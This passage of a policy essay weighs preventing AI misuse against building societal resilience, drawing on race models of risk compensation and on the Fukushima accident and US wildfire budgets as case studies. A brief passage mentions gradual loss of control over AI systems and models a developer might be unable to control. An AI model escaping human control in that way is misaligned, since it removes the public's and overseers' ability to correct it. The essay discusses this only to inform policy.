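Their main historical example is computer security. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders succeeded by rewarding people for reporting flaws, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster, without restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws at a scale no person can match have been free to download for years. Defenders have used them well, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they test than attackers do.

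This is good evidence about software, where a company can repair a flaw and send the repair to every user. Biology is harder because nobody can send a repair to people who have caught a new virus. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the steps an attacker must take to turn a design into a weapon, and they recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures are chokepoints too, although an attacker has to get past several of them.

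The warning about the dam, that a delay makes the eventual damage greater, also holds only if models become more capable in the meantime and nobody improves the defences. If defenders use the time well, the delay reduces the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, since they say testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare.

They doubt that governments will use the time. Resilience requires many decision-makers to work together. A legislature has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to get warnings to schools, hospitals and small businesses. The authors think the US government has become bad at this after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block action. The executive branch, by contrast, can act alone to restrict an AI company. Restriction is also morally satisfying, because the burden falls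 mainly on the companies that create the risk.

On this account, weak government, not restriction, held back resilience, and it also made restriction look attractive. Lifting the restrictions would not make the government any better at coordinating hospitals.

Philanthropists have also neglected resilience, according to *Building global resilience to AI risks* by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. It reports that a large proportion of the money and attention for reducing AI risks goes to prevention. It also describes a $156,770 grant that Founders Pledge made to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for research on how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. Founders Pledge was inviting donations to the fund that made the grant. It gives no totals for spending on prevention or resilience. Better figures exist for climate policy, where Bernardi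 and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. Hospitals, software users and taxpayers have to pay instead. This gives critics a reason to worry, because the developer in the expected-loss model cut prevention when the public paid for response. One answer is to ask companies to contribute more to resilience. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that firms that deploy AI agents make society more vulnerable even if they train no models, and looks for ways to assess what they contribute.

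### Could better protection encourage more risk?

Most published versions of this worry about AI concern safer technology, and their authors usually call the effect risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states, conclude that progress on safety can "embolden actors" to deploy technology they had thought too dangerous. They distinguish this from moral hazard because each state in their model suffers the full harm of a disaster and may still take more risk when the technology becomes safer.

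The model has two states racing to deploy a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge is at one of three levels. In every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one level and decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state at the second level can deploy either the most capable version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. At the third level, the technology is completely safe and always works. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that the paper calls enmity.

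In one of the paper's examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state has reached the second level while its rival is still at the first. If the most capable version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it, both states wait, and they deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If engineers reduce the 22% to 16%, both states deploy their most capable version immediately. Under the paper's other assumptions, this improvement raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to 17%.

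From that point, safety improvements do reduce the risk, because the states have no caution left to give up. Stafford and colleagues conclude that small improvements are the most likely to backfire, and that researchers should sometimes wait until they can offer a large one.

The paper does not cover disaster response, but it is easy to add to the model. If good hospitals and backup systems halve the damage, the harm from a disaster falls from 1 to 0.5, while the harm from losing stays at 0.3. Only the ratio of the two harms affects the states' choices, so they act as if the harms were 1 and 0.6. Better response therefore has the same effect on behaviour as greater enmity, which in this model never makes a disaster less likely and often makes one more likely. The table gives the results for the same example.

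| Situation | Risk when a state deploys its most capable version | Cost of a disaster to each state | Chance the race ends in disaster | Expected damage to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 22% | 1 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Safer technology | 16% | 1 | 17% | 0.17 |
| Better response | 22% | 0.5 | 24% | 0.12 |
| Safer technology and better response | 16% | 0.5 | 17% | 0.09 |

From the starting point, better disaster response makes a disaster about six times as likely and triples the expected damage. But if the technology is already safe enough for both states to deploy it at once, better response leaves the chance of disaster at 17% and halves the damage. So the objection to preparedness is strong only when fear of a disaster is holding the rivals back.

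These figures illustrate how the mechanism works and are not estimates of any real risk. The model assumes that each state knows how far its rival has got and that winning brings a decisive advantage. It also treats the harm from losing as fixed, which may be wrong. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the damage from accidents and misuse. A resilient country that reaches advanced AI second could therefore come out ahead in the long run. If political leaders believed this, coming second would seem less harmful to them, which would offset some or all of the temptation to take risks. Another race model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also suggests that this would help, because races in that model are usually more dangerous when a small lead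 makes victory much more likely.

Other theoretical work supports the general concern. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. The problem may arise even without a rival. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *notes on risk compensation*, considers a single AI lab that chooses how far to push its technology. If the lab's staff think a future without AI would be as bad as a catastrophe caused by AI, the lab takes enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit of additional safety work. If they think the catastrophe would be worse, which the post presumes is more typical, safety work can even reduce the chance of survival.

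There is much less evidence about behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and people also reacted to what their opponent had just done. Competition made the risk worth taking, even for people who judged its size correctly. An AI company may likewise react more to a rival's lead than to the state of the country's hospitals, but the experiment did not vary how well society was prepared.

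### Developers that count on society's defences

Some developers consider society's defences when they decide how to protect or release a model. As described above, Google cites "social adaptation" as one reason not to recommend the highest levels of security for models that could greatly help cyberattackers. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework bases its limits for release on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how resilient society is.

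Under such a rule, a developer could release a more capable model once society's defences improved. That would be an efficient substitution if the defences worked and the people relying on them had agreed to the risk. The framework also calls for more caution with open-weight models than with closed ones, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release. Such a rule is not evidence that Z.AI has released anything sooner than it otherwise would have.

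Who measures society's resilience matters a great deal. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers select the categories of risk, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. The company whose conduct is in question therefore decides which risks society should tolerate. A developer that also judged how much harm society could absorb would have even more discretion, and little reason to be pessimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", so there is little evidence to check such a judgment against. Defences also vary between countries, so a model that American banks can cope with may do far more damage where hospitals and power companies have few security staff but people can download the same weights.

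### Using restriction to buy time

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes a position between restricting AI models permanently and not restricting them at all. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

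Toner objects that governments enforcing a permanent ban would have to monitor more and more people, and that the ban would still become less effective. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Governments can keep track of the few organisations that build the most advanced models, because those models need enormous computing centres. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help make a weapon, and what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop a couple of years later.

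Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to everyone. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to prepare infrastructure operators for AI-driven attacks, build new AI capabilities into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. They can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying wide access. They can also start preparing earlier if researchers get better at predicting dangerous capabilities. Toner thought one buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

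According to Bernardi and colleagues, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread and invested beforehand in strengthening infrastructure against cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan call two more recent efforts, Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme, important but insufficient. They want the same kind of help to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which have weak defences.

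The value of delaying a model's release depends on what defenders can finish in that time. A few months may be enough to find and repair the worst flaws in widely used software, but not to replace a hospital's old computers or build new vaccine factories. For slow projects like these, an early forecast helps more than a short delay.

Toner disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan less than their arguments might suggest. All three support some limited friction before a capability spreads and reject trying to contain it forever. Toner adds that many people who call for strict controls turn out, when pressed, to want only a delay of a year or two. Toner is also less confident about the outcome, warning that even a well-used buffer might not prevent a catastrophe if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

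### Open-weight models and irrecoverable failures

The spread of open-weight models is the best argument for resilience. Tse and colleagues point out that once developers publish a model's weights, they cannot see how people use the model or make anyone install a fix. And if a comparable model is free to download, restricting a closed one does little to stop a determined attacker.

But this also makes the decision to publish more important, because it is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. Tse and colleagues therefore want tests to trigger concern at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also note that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at first the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This gives defenders a little more time before smaller groups gain the same abilities.

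Resilience has least to offer against irrecoverable failures. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is about misuse, and Toner explicitly leaves out losing control of AI systems. Bernardi and colleagues do consider a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions until nobody can oversee them. They suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, much as competition authorities act against harmful corporate decisions. This works only while the agencies still have the power to remove them. Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that even a temporary failure to stop some harms early could make them permanent.

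A company usually makes one release decision for a model that could fail in several ways. Good spam filters and well-trained staff may justify releasing a model that writes convincing phishing emails, but not one that its developer might be unable to control.

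## Fukushima: when planning for an accident meant admitting one was possible

International nuclear safety standards set out how power plants should combine preventing accidents with preparing to respond to them. Japan followed only part of these standards before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Several inquiries have since examined why, and their evidence helps show whether too much attention to prevention had left the country unready to respond.

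### The five layers of nuclear safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes five levels of protection, each taking effect if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means | Japan before March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction and operation | Part of the official approach |
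| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Automatic controls and monitoring | Part of the official approach |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems | Part of the official approach |
| 4 | Manage worse accidents, including a damaged core | Extra equipment, trained staff, emergency procedures | Left to the operators |
| 5 | Protect people outside the plant | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls | Required, but with small zones and weak drills |

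If we define the failure as damage to the reactor core, the first three levels are prevention and the fifth is response. The fourth includes both, because staff first try to save the core and then, if it melts, try to keep the radioactive material inside the building.

The IAEA puts prevention first because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves normal operation, which makes later measures less reliable. But it doesn't let prevention or preparation crowd out the other. Operators may not use accident management plans to excuse a poor design. And dismissing emergency plans for the surrounding area would be inconsistent with defence in depth, however well the first four levels are expected to work. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five levels.

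The levels multiply each other's protection only if they fail independently. If three independent levels each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. But if one flood can disable all three, the chance of disaster becomes the chance of that flood. Large tsunamis had struck the region around Fukushima Daiichi about once every thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one during a plant's 40 years of operation is about 4%.

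### What Japan required and what it left to operators

Japan's approach rested on the first three levels, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2*. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 led other countries to pay more attention to accidents beyond what a plant's designers had assumed. In 1991 a panel of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that supervised nuclear regulation, decided that operators should prepare for such accidents using their own expertise, without detailed regulation.

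*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), from an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, describes the results. The operators' plans covered causes inside the plant, such as human error, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the equipment for severe accidents was less robust than the ordinary safety equipment it was meant to back up. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators they could ignore station blackouts, in which a plant loses its electricity supply. NISA argued that a blackout was unlikely and that the plants had other safeguards, but it had the operators draft this justification.

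An exchange in a 2007 court case shows the reasoning. Kingston (2012), in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, recounts that lawyers asked Haruki Madarame, an expert witness for a power company, what would happen if a plant lost all its backup electricity. Madarame, who became chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission in 2010, replied, "If we took all these possibilities into account, we could never build anything." This is reasonable as a point about design, since engineers can't design for every possibility, but the fourth and fifth levels are there to deal with whatever the design leaves out.

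The fifth level existed in law. After a fatal accident at a uranium plant in Tokaimura in 1999, Japan passed an act on nuclear emergencies that gave NISA the leading role, and the government held regular drills. But Fukushima Prefecture's plan did not account for the possibility that a natural disaster might cause a nuclear one.

### The promise of absolute safety

A separate independent commission, set up by a private foundation, blamed what it called the myth of absolute safety. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) summarises its argument. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and more than 30 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons. To overcome public fear, business leaders and officials who wanted nuclear power ran media campaigns assuring people that the plants were safe. In time, the companies and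 regulators came to believe it themselves.

The promise made preparation awkward, because a realistic accident drill or a visible safety improvement would show that a company's plants had not been perfectly safe. Companies feared that the public would then turn against nuclear power. Yoichi Funabashi, who chaired the foundation, gave an example in a talk reported in *Japan's mistakes* (Powell, 2012). Engineers had designed radiation-resistant robots for use in a nuclear disaster, but no utility would buy them, because buying them would have given the impression that plants "were not 100 percent safe".

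Other inquiries found the same belief. The IAEA's director general concluded that people in Japan had widely assumed a major accident was "simply unthinkable" (Dalton, 2015, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was 'Simply Unthinkable', Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). In a survey of evacuees for the National Diet's inquiry, a former contract worker from the town of Okuma recalled asking a team leader what would happen if a tsunami like the one in Sumatra hit Japan. The team leader said it was impossible and nobody needed to think about it.

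### The dispute over emergency zones in 2006

The best documentary evidence for this mechanism comes from a dispute over how far from a plant authorities should plan for an evacuation. The Asahi Shimbun reconstructed the dispute from official documents in *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents*. Japan's emergency planning zone extended 8 to 10 km from each plant. Under new standards the IAEA was preparing, everyone within 5 km would leave immediately after a serious accident, and authorities would prepare urgent protection, such as sheltering, for people up to 30 km away.

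In March 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission formed a group to bring Japan's guidelines into line. NISA wrote in April asking the commission to stop, because the discussion could cause confusion and make people more anxious about nuclear safety. NISA also mentioned that the government might have to provide more financial support. The commission refused, and in June NISA called the commission's decision to start the review "careless". The group resumed work in August, and some experts argued that the new zones would make it easier to cope with accidents. By November, commission members were saying the existing guidelines were good enough, and the group dropped the plan.

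Emails that the Nuclear Safety Commission released support this account. In them, NISA warned that larger zones "could cause social unrest and increase popular anxiety", according to The Japan Times' *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012). The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NISA boss opposed widening nuke plant emergency response zones* reports that the agency's head fought the plan.

The National Diet's inquiry puts more of the blame on the Nuclear Safety Commission. It found that the commission feared that news of extra protection would worry residents who had repeatedly been assured of safety, and that they might then oppose a project to use plutonium fuel. The accounts differ on who was most responsible but agree on the motive. NISA's remark about financial support suggests that cost also played some part.

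The Asahi Shimbun's reporters believed that with the new zones, people within 30 km would have received instructions on the first day to leave or stay indoors, and could have taken iodine to protect their thyroids. This assumes the instructions would have reached them, which is doubtful because the earthquake cut communications. The more certain benefit is that towns and hospitals up to 30 km away would have had five years to make plans.

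### What happened during the accident

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's external power. The three working reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. About 45 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and destroyed the pumps that carried heat to the sea. Over the next three days, the fuel in all three reactors melted.

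The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had held drills, but Kobayashi reports in *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency* that former team leaders said staff in them were "like scripted actors". During the accident, 27 managers sat at a round table and reported in turn over a microphone. At 17:15 on the first day, a technical officer warned that the water in Unit 1 could fall to the top of the fuel within an hour. TEPCO later estimated that it did so at about 18:10. The plant's director, Masao Yoshida, later told investigators that he had not heard the warning. Other teams were waiting for the microphone to report on matters such as arranging buses.

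TEPCO's emergency manual was written for staff who could read the reactors' instruments, but the instruments had no power. When workers tried to vent steam to relieve pressure in the reactors, they had to read the manual by flashlight and found that diagrams were missing. Two days into the accident, TEPCO ordered two tonnes of ice for cooling before anyone had worked out how to use it. A helicopter delivered the ice to another plant, where it melted.

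The government was no better prepared. The National Diet's inquiry found that the government's local response centre had lost power and that the prime minister's office took two hours to declare an emergency after TEPCO reported that the legal conditions had been met. Prime Minister Naoto Kan did not fully realise that the declaration was a necessary first step. His office distrusted the information from TEPCO and NISA and began to contact the plant directly. Kan then flew there, which took up the managers' time and confused the chain of command.

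The prefecture ordered people within 2 km of the plant to leave. Half an hour later, at 21:23, the central government extended this to 3 km. By then, only 20% of the host town's residents knew there had been an accident. By the following evening the radius was 20 km. In total, 146,520 people left under government orders, many with only bare necessities. Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors was working, and about half the residents of the town of Namie fled to areas with high radiation. Hospitals and nursing homes struggled to find transport, and 60 patients died that month from complications of the evacuation. In the inquiry's survey, fewer than 15% of evacuees had received training for a nuclear evacuation, and fewer than 10% had ever been told that an accident was possible.

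Poor planning did not cause all of this, because the earthquake and tsunami would have blocked roads and cut telephone lines in any case. Better training might not have saved Unit 1 either. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Carnegie Endowment, 2012) estimates that fuel damage began there three or four hours after the earthquake, and for almost three hours the operators had no working instruments. Damage began after about 43 hours in Unit 3 and 77 hours in Unit 2, which would have given a well-prepared team far more time. Kobayashi credits information sharing and logistics for a better result at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, although the tsunami there was only about 9 metres high, compared with 13 at Fukushima Daiichi. Planning would most clearly have helped the evacuation, since officials can arrange transport and beds for hospital patients long before an accident.

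### Prevention was weak too

TEPCO had poor defences against a tsunami as well as poor plans for a meltdown, so strong prevention does not explain its weak response planning. The plant's licence assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres. In 2002, TEPCO raised its own estimate to 5.7 metres, higher than the ground where the seawater pumps stood, but NISA did not review the new figure or update the licence. In 2008, TEPCO's preliminary simulations suggested that it was still seriously underestimating the danger. The company did not follow them up, and it reported them to NISA only on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

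According to Benedict, those simulations showed waves of up to 52 feet, or about 16 metres. A higher sea wall would have taken about four years to build and cost several billion yen, which TEPCO could afford. But a manager warned that if the company spoiled the natural scenery for the sake of safety, local people might start asking questions about the plant. The fear of alarming the public held back prevention, just as it had held back the purchase of robots and the new evacuation zones.

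There were also ways to protect the plant without a sea wall. The Carnegie Endowment lists moving the emergency generators and batteries to higher ground or putting them in watertight bunkers. European operators had strengthened their plants against extreme events after a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France, and Japanese operators knew about this.

Fukushima is evidence that a public promise of perfect prevention can damage both prevention and response. It is poor evidence that spending on prevention takes money from response, because TEPCO neglected both as nuclear power became less profitable and the company put more emphasis on cutting costs. A drill that began with a flood and a total loss of power could have helped with both, by revealing the missing diagrams and perhaps leading someone to ask why the generators stood where water could reach them.

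### Regulatory capture as a rival explanation

The National Diet's inquiry instead gives the main cause as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the operators for expertise. Through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the operators lobbied against rules that might force them to shut down or rebuild old reactors. When regulators began moving towards binding rules for severe accidents in 2010, the federation lobbied to slow them down. NISA also let TEPCO move its own deadline for finishing an earthquake safety review from June 2009 to January 2016.

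On this account, the safety myth was mainly a convenient excuse. Capture explains the delayed earthquake work well, because reinforcing old reactors is expensive and interrupts their operation. It explains the robots and the evacuation zones less well, because neither would have required a reactor to shut down and the recorded objections to them were mostly about public opinion. However, *Electric companies opposed stronger anti-disaster measures at nuclear plants* (2012) reports that power companies did oppose the new zones after the Nuclear Safety Commission returned to the subject in December 2010. The article appeared in Japan Press Weekly, a partisan publication, and cited the commission's documents.

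The two explanations also reinforce each other. Opponents of nuclear power were suing the operators and could cite any new safety rule in court as evidence that the old plants were dangerous. The regulators and companies had publicly guaranteed safety, so both had a reason to avoid such rules. Either an honest regulator or a public that had never been promised absolute safety might have broken this arrangement.

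In 2012, Japan tried the first of these remedies by replacing NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power.

### The ten-year review and the "new safety myth"

A successor to the independent commission examined the results about a decade after the accident. In *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the concluding chapter of its report, Suzuki writes that the new rules include defence in depth. They accept that a severe accident is possible and that residents may have to leave. According to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, the guidelines also adopted zones of 5 km and 5 to 30 km. NISA had resisted these zones in 2006.

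Suzuki nevertheless warns of a "new safety myth", in which the regulator sets tasks like a teacher setting homework, the operators complete them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. Local governments write an evacuation manual and submit it for approval, but if an accident differs from the one the manual plans for, officials will have to improvise, as they did in 2011. One operator's executives told the review that once a plant meets the requirements, neither the companies nor the regulator sees a need to improve safety further.

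Suzuki attributes this partly to the effort to end regulatory capture. The new regulator was so anxious to appear independent that it isolated itself from the industry. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, insisted on meeting operators in public, because private meetings would make people suspicious. Suzuki thinks operators, whom the public still distrusts, cannot easily propose changes in that setting, even ones that would make a plant safer.

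This evidence comes largely from interviews, some with people who had an interest in lighter regulation. It shows how compliance could replace judgement, but not that Japanese plants are less safe than they would be under looser rules. Response has also improved. Kobayashi reports that TEPCO replaced the 27-person round table with the American Incident Command System, in which only three to seven people report directly to each commander.

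Suzuki proposes that the regulator set a goal, such as preventing harm to residents, and that each operator work out how to meet it. The regulator would then check the plan and license it. This is uncomfortably similar to the 1991 decision, which also trusted operators to choose their own methods, but the regulator would now have to approve the result. The proposal therefore depends on a regulator that is willing to reject a bad plan and knows enough to recognise one. Drills could provide some of that knowledge. A former TEPCO team leader told Kobayashi that staff need to practise repeatedly without a script, and a regulator would learn much more from an evacuation drill of that kind than from a manual.

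## Wildfire and disaster relief in the United States: response spending against prevention spending

In Japan, the promise that accidents could not happen weakened both prevention and response. The problem in American wildfire policy has been simpler. Prevention and response shared one budget, and firefighting was always the more urgent expense. The US Forest Service manages 193 million acres of national forest and grassland, where it fights fires, thins dense trees, clears brush and burns undergrowth on purpose in safe conditions. If the failure is a destructive wildfire, firefighting is response and the other work is prevention.

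### How firefighting took over the budget

The U.S. Forest Service's *The Rising Cost of Fire Operations* (2015) reports that fire took up 16% of the agency's annual budget in 1995 and 52% in 2015. Between 1998 and 2015, its fire staff grew from about 5,700 to more than 12,000, while the staff who managed national forest land fell by 39%, from about 18,000 to fewer than 11,000. Their combined number hardly changed, so the agency had in effect replaced land managers with fire staff.

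Fighting fires had become more expensive because fire seasons were longer, more people had built houses near forests, and the forests held more fuel. The Forest Service based each year's firefighting budget on its average costs over the previous ten years, so the budget rose as costs did. But the agency's regular budget stayed roughly flat, according to *Forest Service Report* (2015), a press release from its parent department, the USDA, so every increase for firefighting reduced the money for other programmes. Between the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, the firefighting budget grew by $115 million and other programmes lost the same amount.

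The debate about AI companies' safety policies lacks this kind of evidence, which shows money moving from one use to the other. But the evidence does not show how much of the lost money would have gone to prevention. Many of the shrinking programmes had little to do with fire. Between 2001 and 2015, funding for buildings fell by 68% after inflation, and funding for roads by 46%. The closest measure of lost prevention is the 24% fall in funding for the programme that manages vegetation and watersheds. That programme pays for work that makes forests less likely to burn severely, but also for improving water quality and controlling invasive species.

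The 52% for fire also includes some prevention, because it covers a budget line called "preparedness", which the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for Wildfire Management* (2025) defines as prevention, detection, equipment and training. The Forest Service was also not a neutral source, since it published these figures while its department was asking Congress to change how firefighting was funded.

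### Fire borrowing

A firefighting budget based on a ten-year average is too low in a bad year. When the money ran out in midsummer, the Forest Service took money from its other accounts, a practice known as fire borrowing. Work funded by those accounts stopped until Congress repaid the money, and Congress did not always repay it. The agency borrowed this way seven times between 2002 and 2015.

Budget data obtained by Greenwire, a news service of E&E News, showed that the agency had transferred $3.2 billion to firefighting since 2002. Only about $10 million of that, or 0.3%, came from the hazardous fuels programme, which removes flammable trees and brush. This mostly contradicts the frequent claim by politicians and conservationists that borrowing took money from the programmes that prevent fires. More than half of the $3.2 billion came from permanent funds outside the annual budget, including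 $843 million from a fund that uses income from timber sales to replant trees and improve wildlife habitat. Another $382 million came from an account for recreation sites, roads and research buildings, and $300 million from accounts for buying land.

Andy Stahl, who ran Forest Service Employees for Environmental Ethics, went through the Forest Service's list of more than 300 projects that borrowing had delayed or cancelled in 2012 and 2013. Only 13 would have reduced the risk of a major fire. Managers had deliberately protected projects that reduced fire risk. When the head of the agency warned staff in August 2013 that borrowing was coming, he told them to put off new contracts "other than hazardous fuels projects".

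The agency replied that it had other means of prevention besides the hazardous fuels programme, and a spokeswoman said that all eleven programmes it borrowed from in 2013 reduced the threat of fire to some degree. Nearly half a billion dollars of the transfers came from the National Forest System account, which partly funds a restoration programme that also removes flammable vegetation. The loss to prevention was therefore more than $10 million, though the data don't show how much more. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The agency wanted Congress to pay for large fires from disaster funds, and Stahl's group opposed this as a "blank check" for wasteful firefighting.

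Barringer's article *Are Forest Managers Robbing the Future to Pay for Present-Day Fires?* gives a different figure. An agency representative said that the Forest Service borrowed $700 million in 2015 alone, including $22 million from a fuels reduction programme. The $22 million is more than twice Greenwire's total for fuels reduction since 2002. Timing probably explains the difference. Greenwire's article dates from about August 2015, during the fire season, so its data probably leave out most of that year's borrowing. If so, the two figures add up to $32 million out of $3.9 billion, still less than 1%.

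In 2015, however, the share was about 3%, roughly ten times what it had been before. Mark Rey, a former undersecretary of agriculture, gave Barringer a reason why borrowing had begun to affect other work. Timber sales used to fill the agency's trust funds with cash that it could borrow without disrupting other programs. By the time of the interview, sales were much smaller and the trust funds ran out quickly. After that, Rey said, "the first place to borrow is fuels reduction". The 2015 figure suggests that managers could protect prevention only while they had other money to borrow, though it covers just one year.

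The gradual decline in annual budgets probably did more damage than borrowing, though borrowing got most of the attention. Borrowing averaged about $250 million a year between 2002 and 2015, and Congress usually repaid at least some of it. By 2015, the National Forest System was receiving nearly $475 million a year less than in 1995, adjusted for inflation, and Congress did not repay that difference.

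### What Congress changed in 2018

Congress had already tried once to end borrowing, with a reserve fund called FLAME that began in the 2010 fiscal year. The Forest Service used up the reserve in every year but one and still had to borrow in four of those years, according to *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund* (2026), a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. FLAME was part of the agency's ordinary budget, so it did not relieve the pressure on other programmes.

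A 2018 law fixed the ordinary firefighting budget at the 2015 level, so that it no longer rose with the ten-year average. That level is $1.011 billion for the Forest Service and $384 million for the Interior Department, which manages other federal land. The law also created a reserve that does not count against the limits on ordinary spending. The agencies can use this reserve only for emergency firefighting, after their ordinary money has run out. It started at $2.25 billion in the 2020 fiscal year and grows by $100 million a year until 2027.

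The fixed budget was meant to stop firefighting from gradually taking up money for other programmes, and the reserve was meant to make borrowing unnecessary. In July 2023, the Forest Service reported that its ordinary firefighting money would run out within 30 days. It could now draw on the reserve, whereas the old rules would have forced it to take money from other programmes. The change had not yet taken effect in 2018, when the agency took $720 million from other work. In May 2019, its chief told a Senate subcommittee that the accounts it used for borrowing were almost empty.

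Congress has put the maximum amount into the reserve every year. Federal funding for fighting wildfires totalled $4.244 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, including $2.85 billion in the reserve. Prevention gets far less. For 2025, the Congressional Research Service reports $390 million in regular funding for removing hazardous fuels, plus $259 million in emergency money from the 2021 infrastructure law. Together that is about 16 cents for every dollar available for firefighting, or 9 cents without the emergency money. The comparison is rough because other programmes also remove fuel and the agencies can carry unspent reserve money into the next year.

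From 2024 to 2025, the reserve grew by $100 million while regular funding for fuel removal stayed the same. Under the old rules, a firefighting increase of that size would have come out of other programmes. For 2026, the Forest Service's fuels programme received only a slight increase, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Passes FY2026 Wildfire Funding Bill*.

The same group thinks it is too early to say that the 2018 law has ended borrowing. The Forest Service can still legally transfer money, and the two agencies have not consistently published the required reports on how they use the reserve. The law also did not address the incentive to put out fires at any cost, and a large fund that can pay only for firefighting may strengthen that incentive.

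### How firefighting adds to the danger

For much of the twentieth century, forest managers tried to put out every fire quickly. Small fires had regularly cleared away brush and young trees. Without them, this fuel built up until fires became much harder to stop. In their review of the economics of wildfire, Bayham et al. (2022) attribute this buildup to the success of firefighting.

In the expected-loss model, the probability of a failure depended only on prevention spending. With wildfires, response affects it too, because each fire that crews put out leaves more fuel for a later one. Better budget rules can't solve this, since it would happen even if Congress funded both prevention and response generously. Letting some fires burn when they threaten nobody and deliberately setting more in safe weather would help, but these measures are unpopular and especially difficult near houses.

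In 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration reorganised federal firefighting and pushed "full suppression" during a season of record fires, and scientists warned that this could harm forest health, according to CalMatters' *As wildfires rage, California braces for Trump's firefighting overhaul* (2026). Decades of firefighting and drought had already left Western forests full of dry fuel, according to The Colorado Sun's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026). One season is too short to judge the strategy, because its benefits are immediate but any extra fuel it leaves will burn years later.

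### Paying to protect houses in dangerous places

Public firefighting also affects where people build. The federal government pays for most firefighting on its own land and reimburses states and local governments for 75% of the cost of some large fires elsewhere, but homeowners and local governments decide where houses go. This is a clear opportunity for moral hazard, because those who decide don't pay the full cost of protecting the houses. *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2019) calculates how large this subsidy is.

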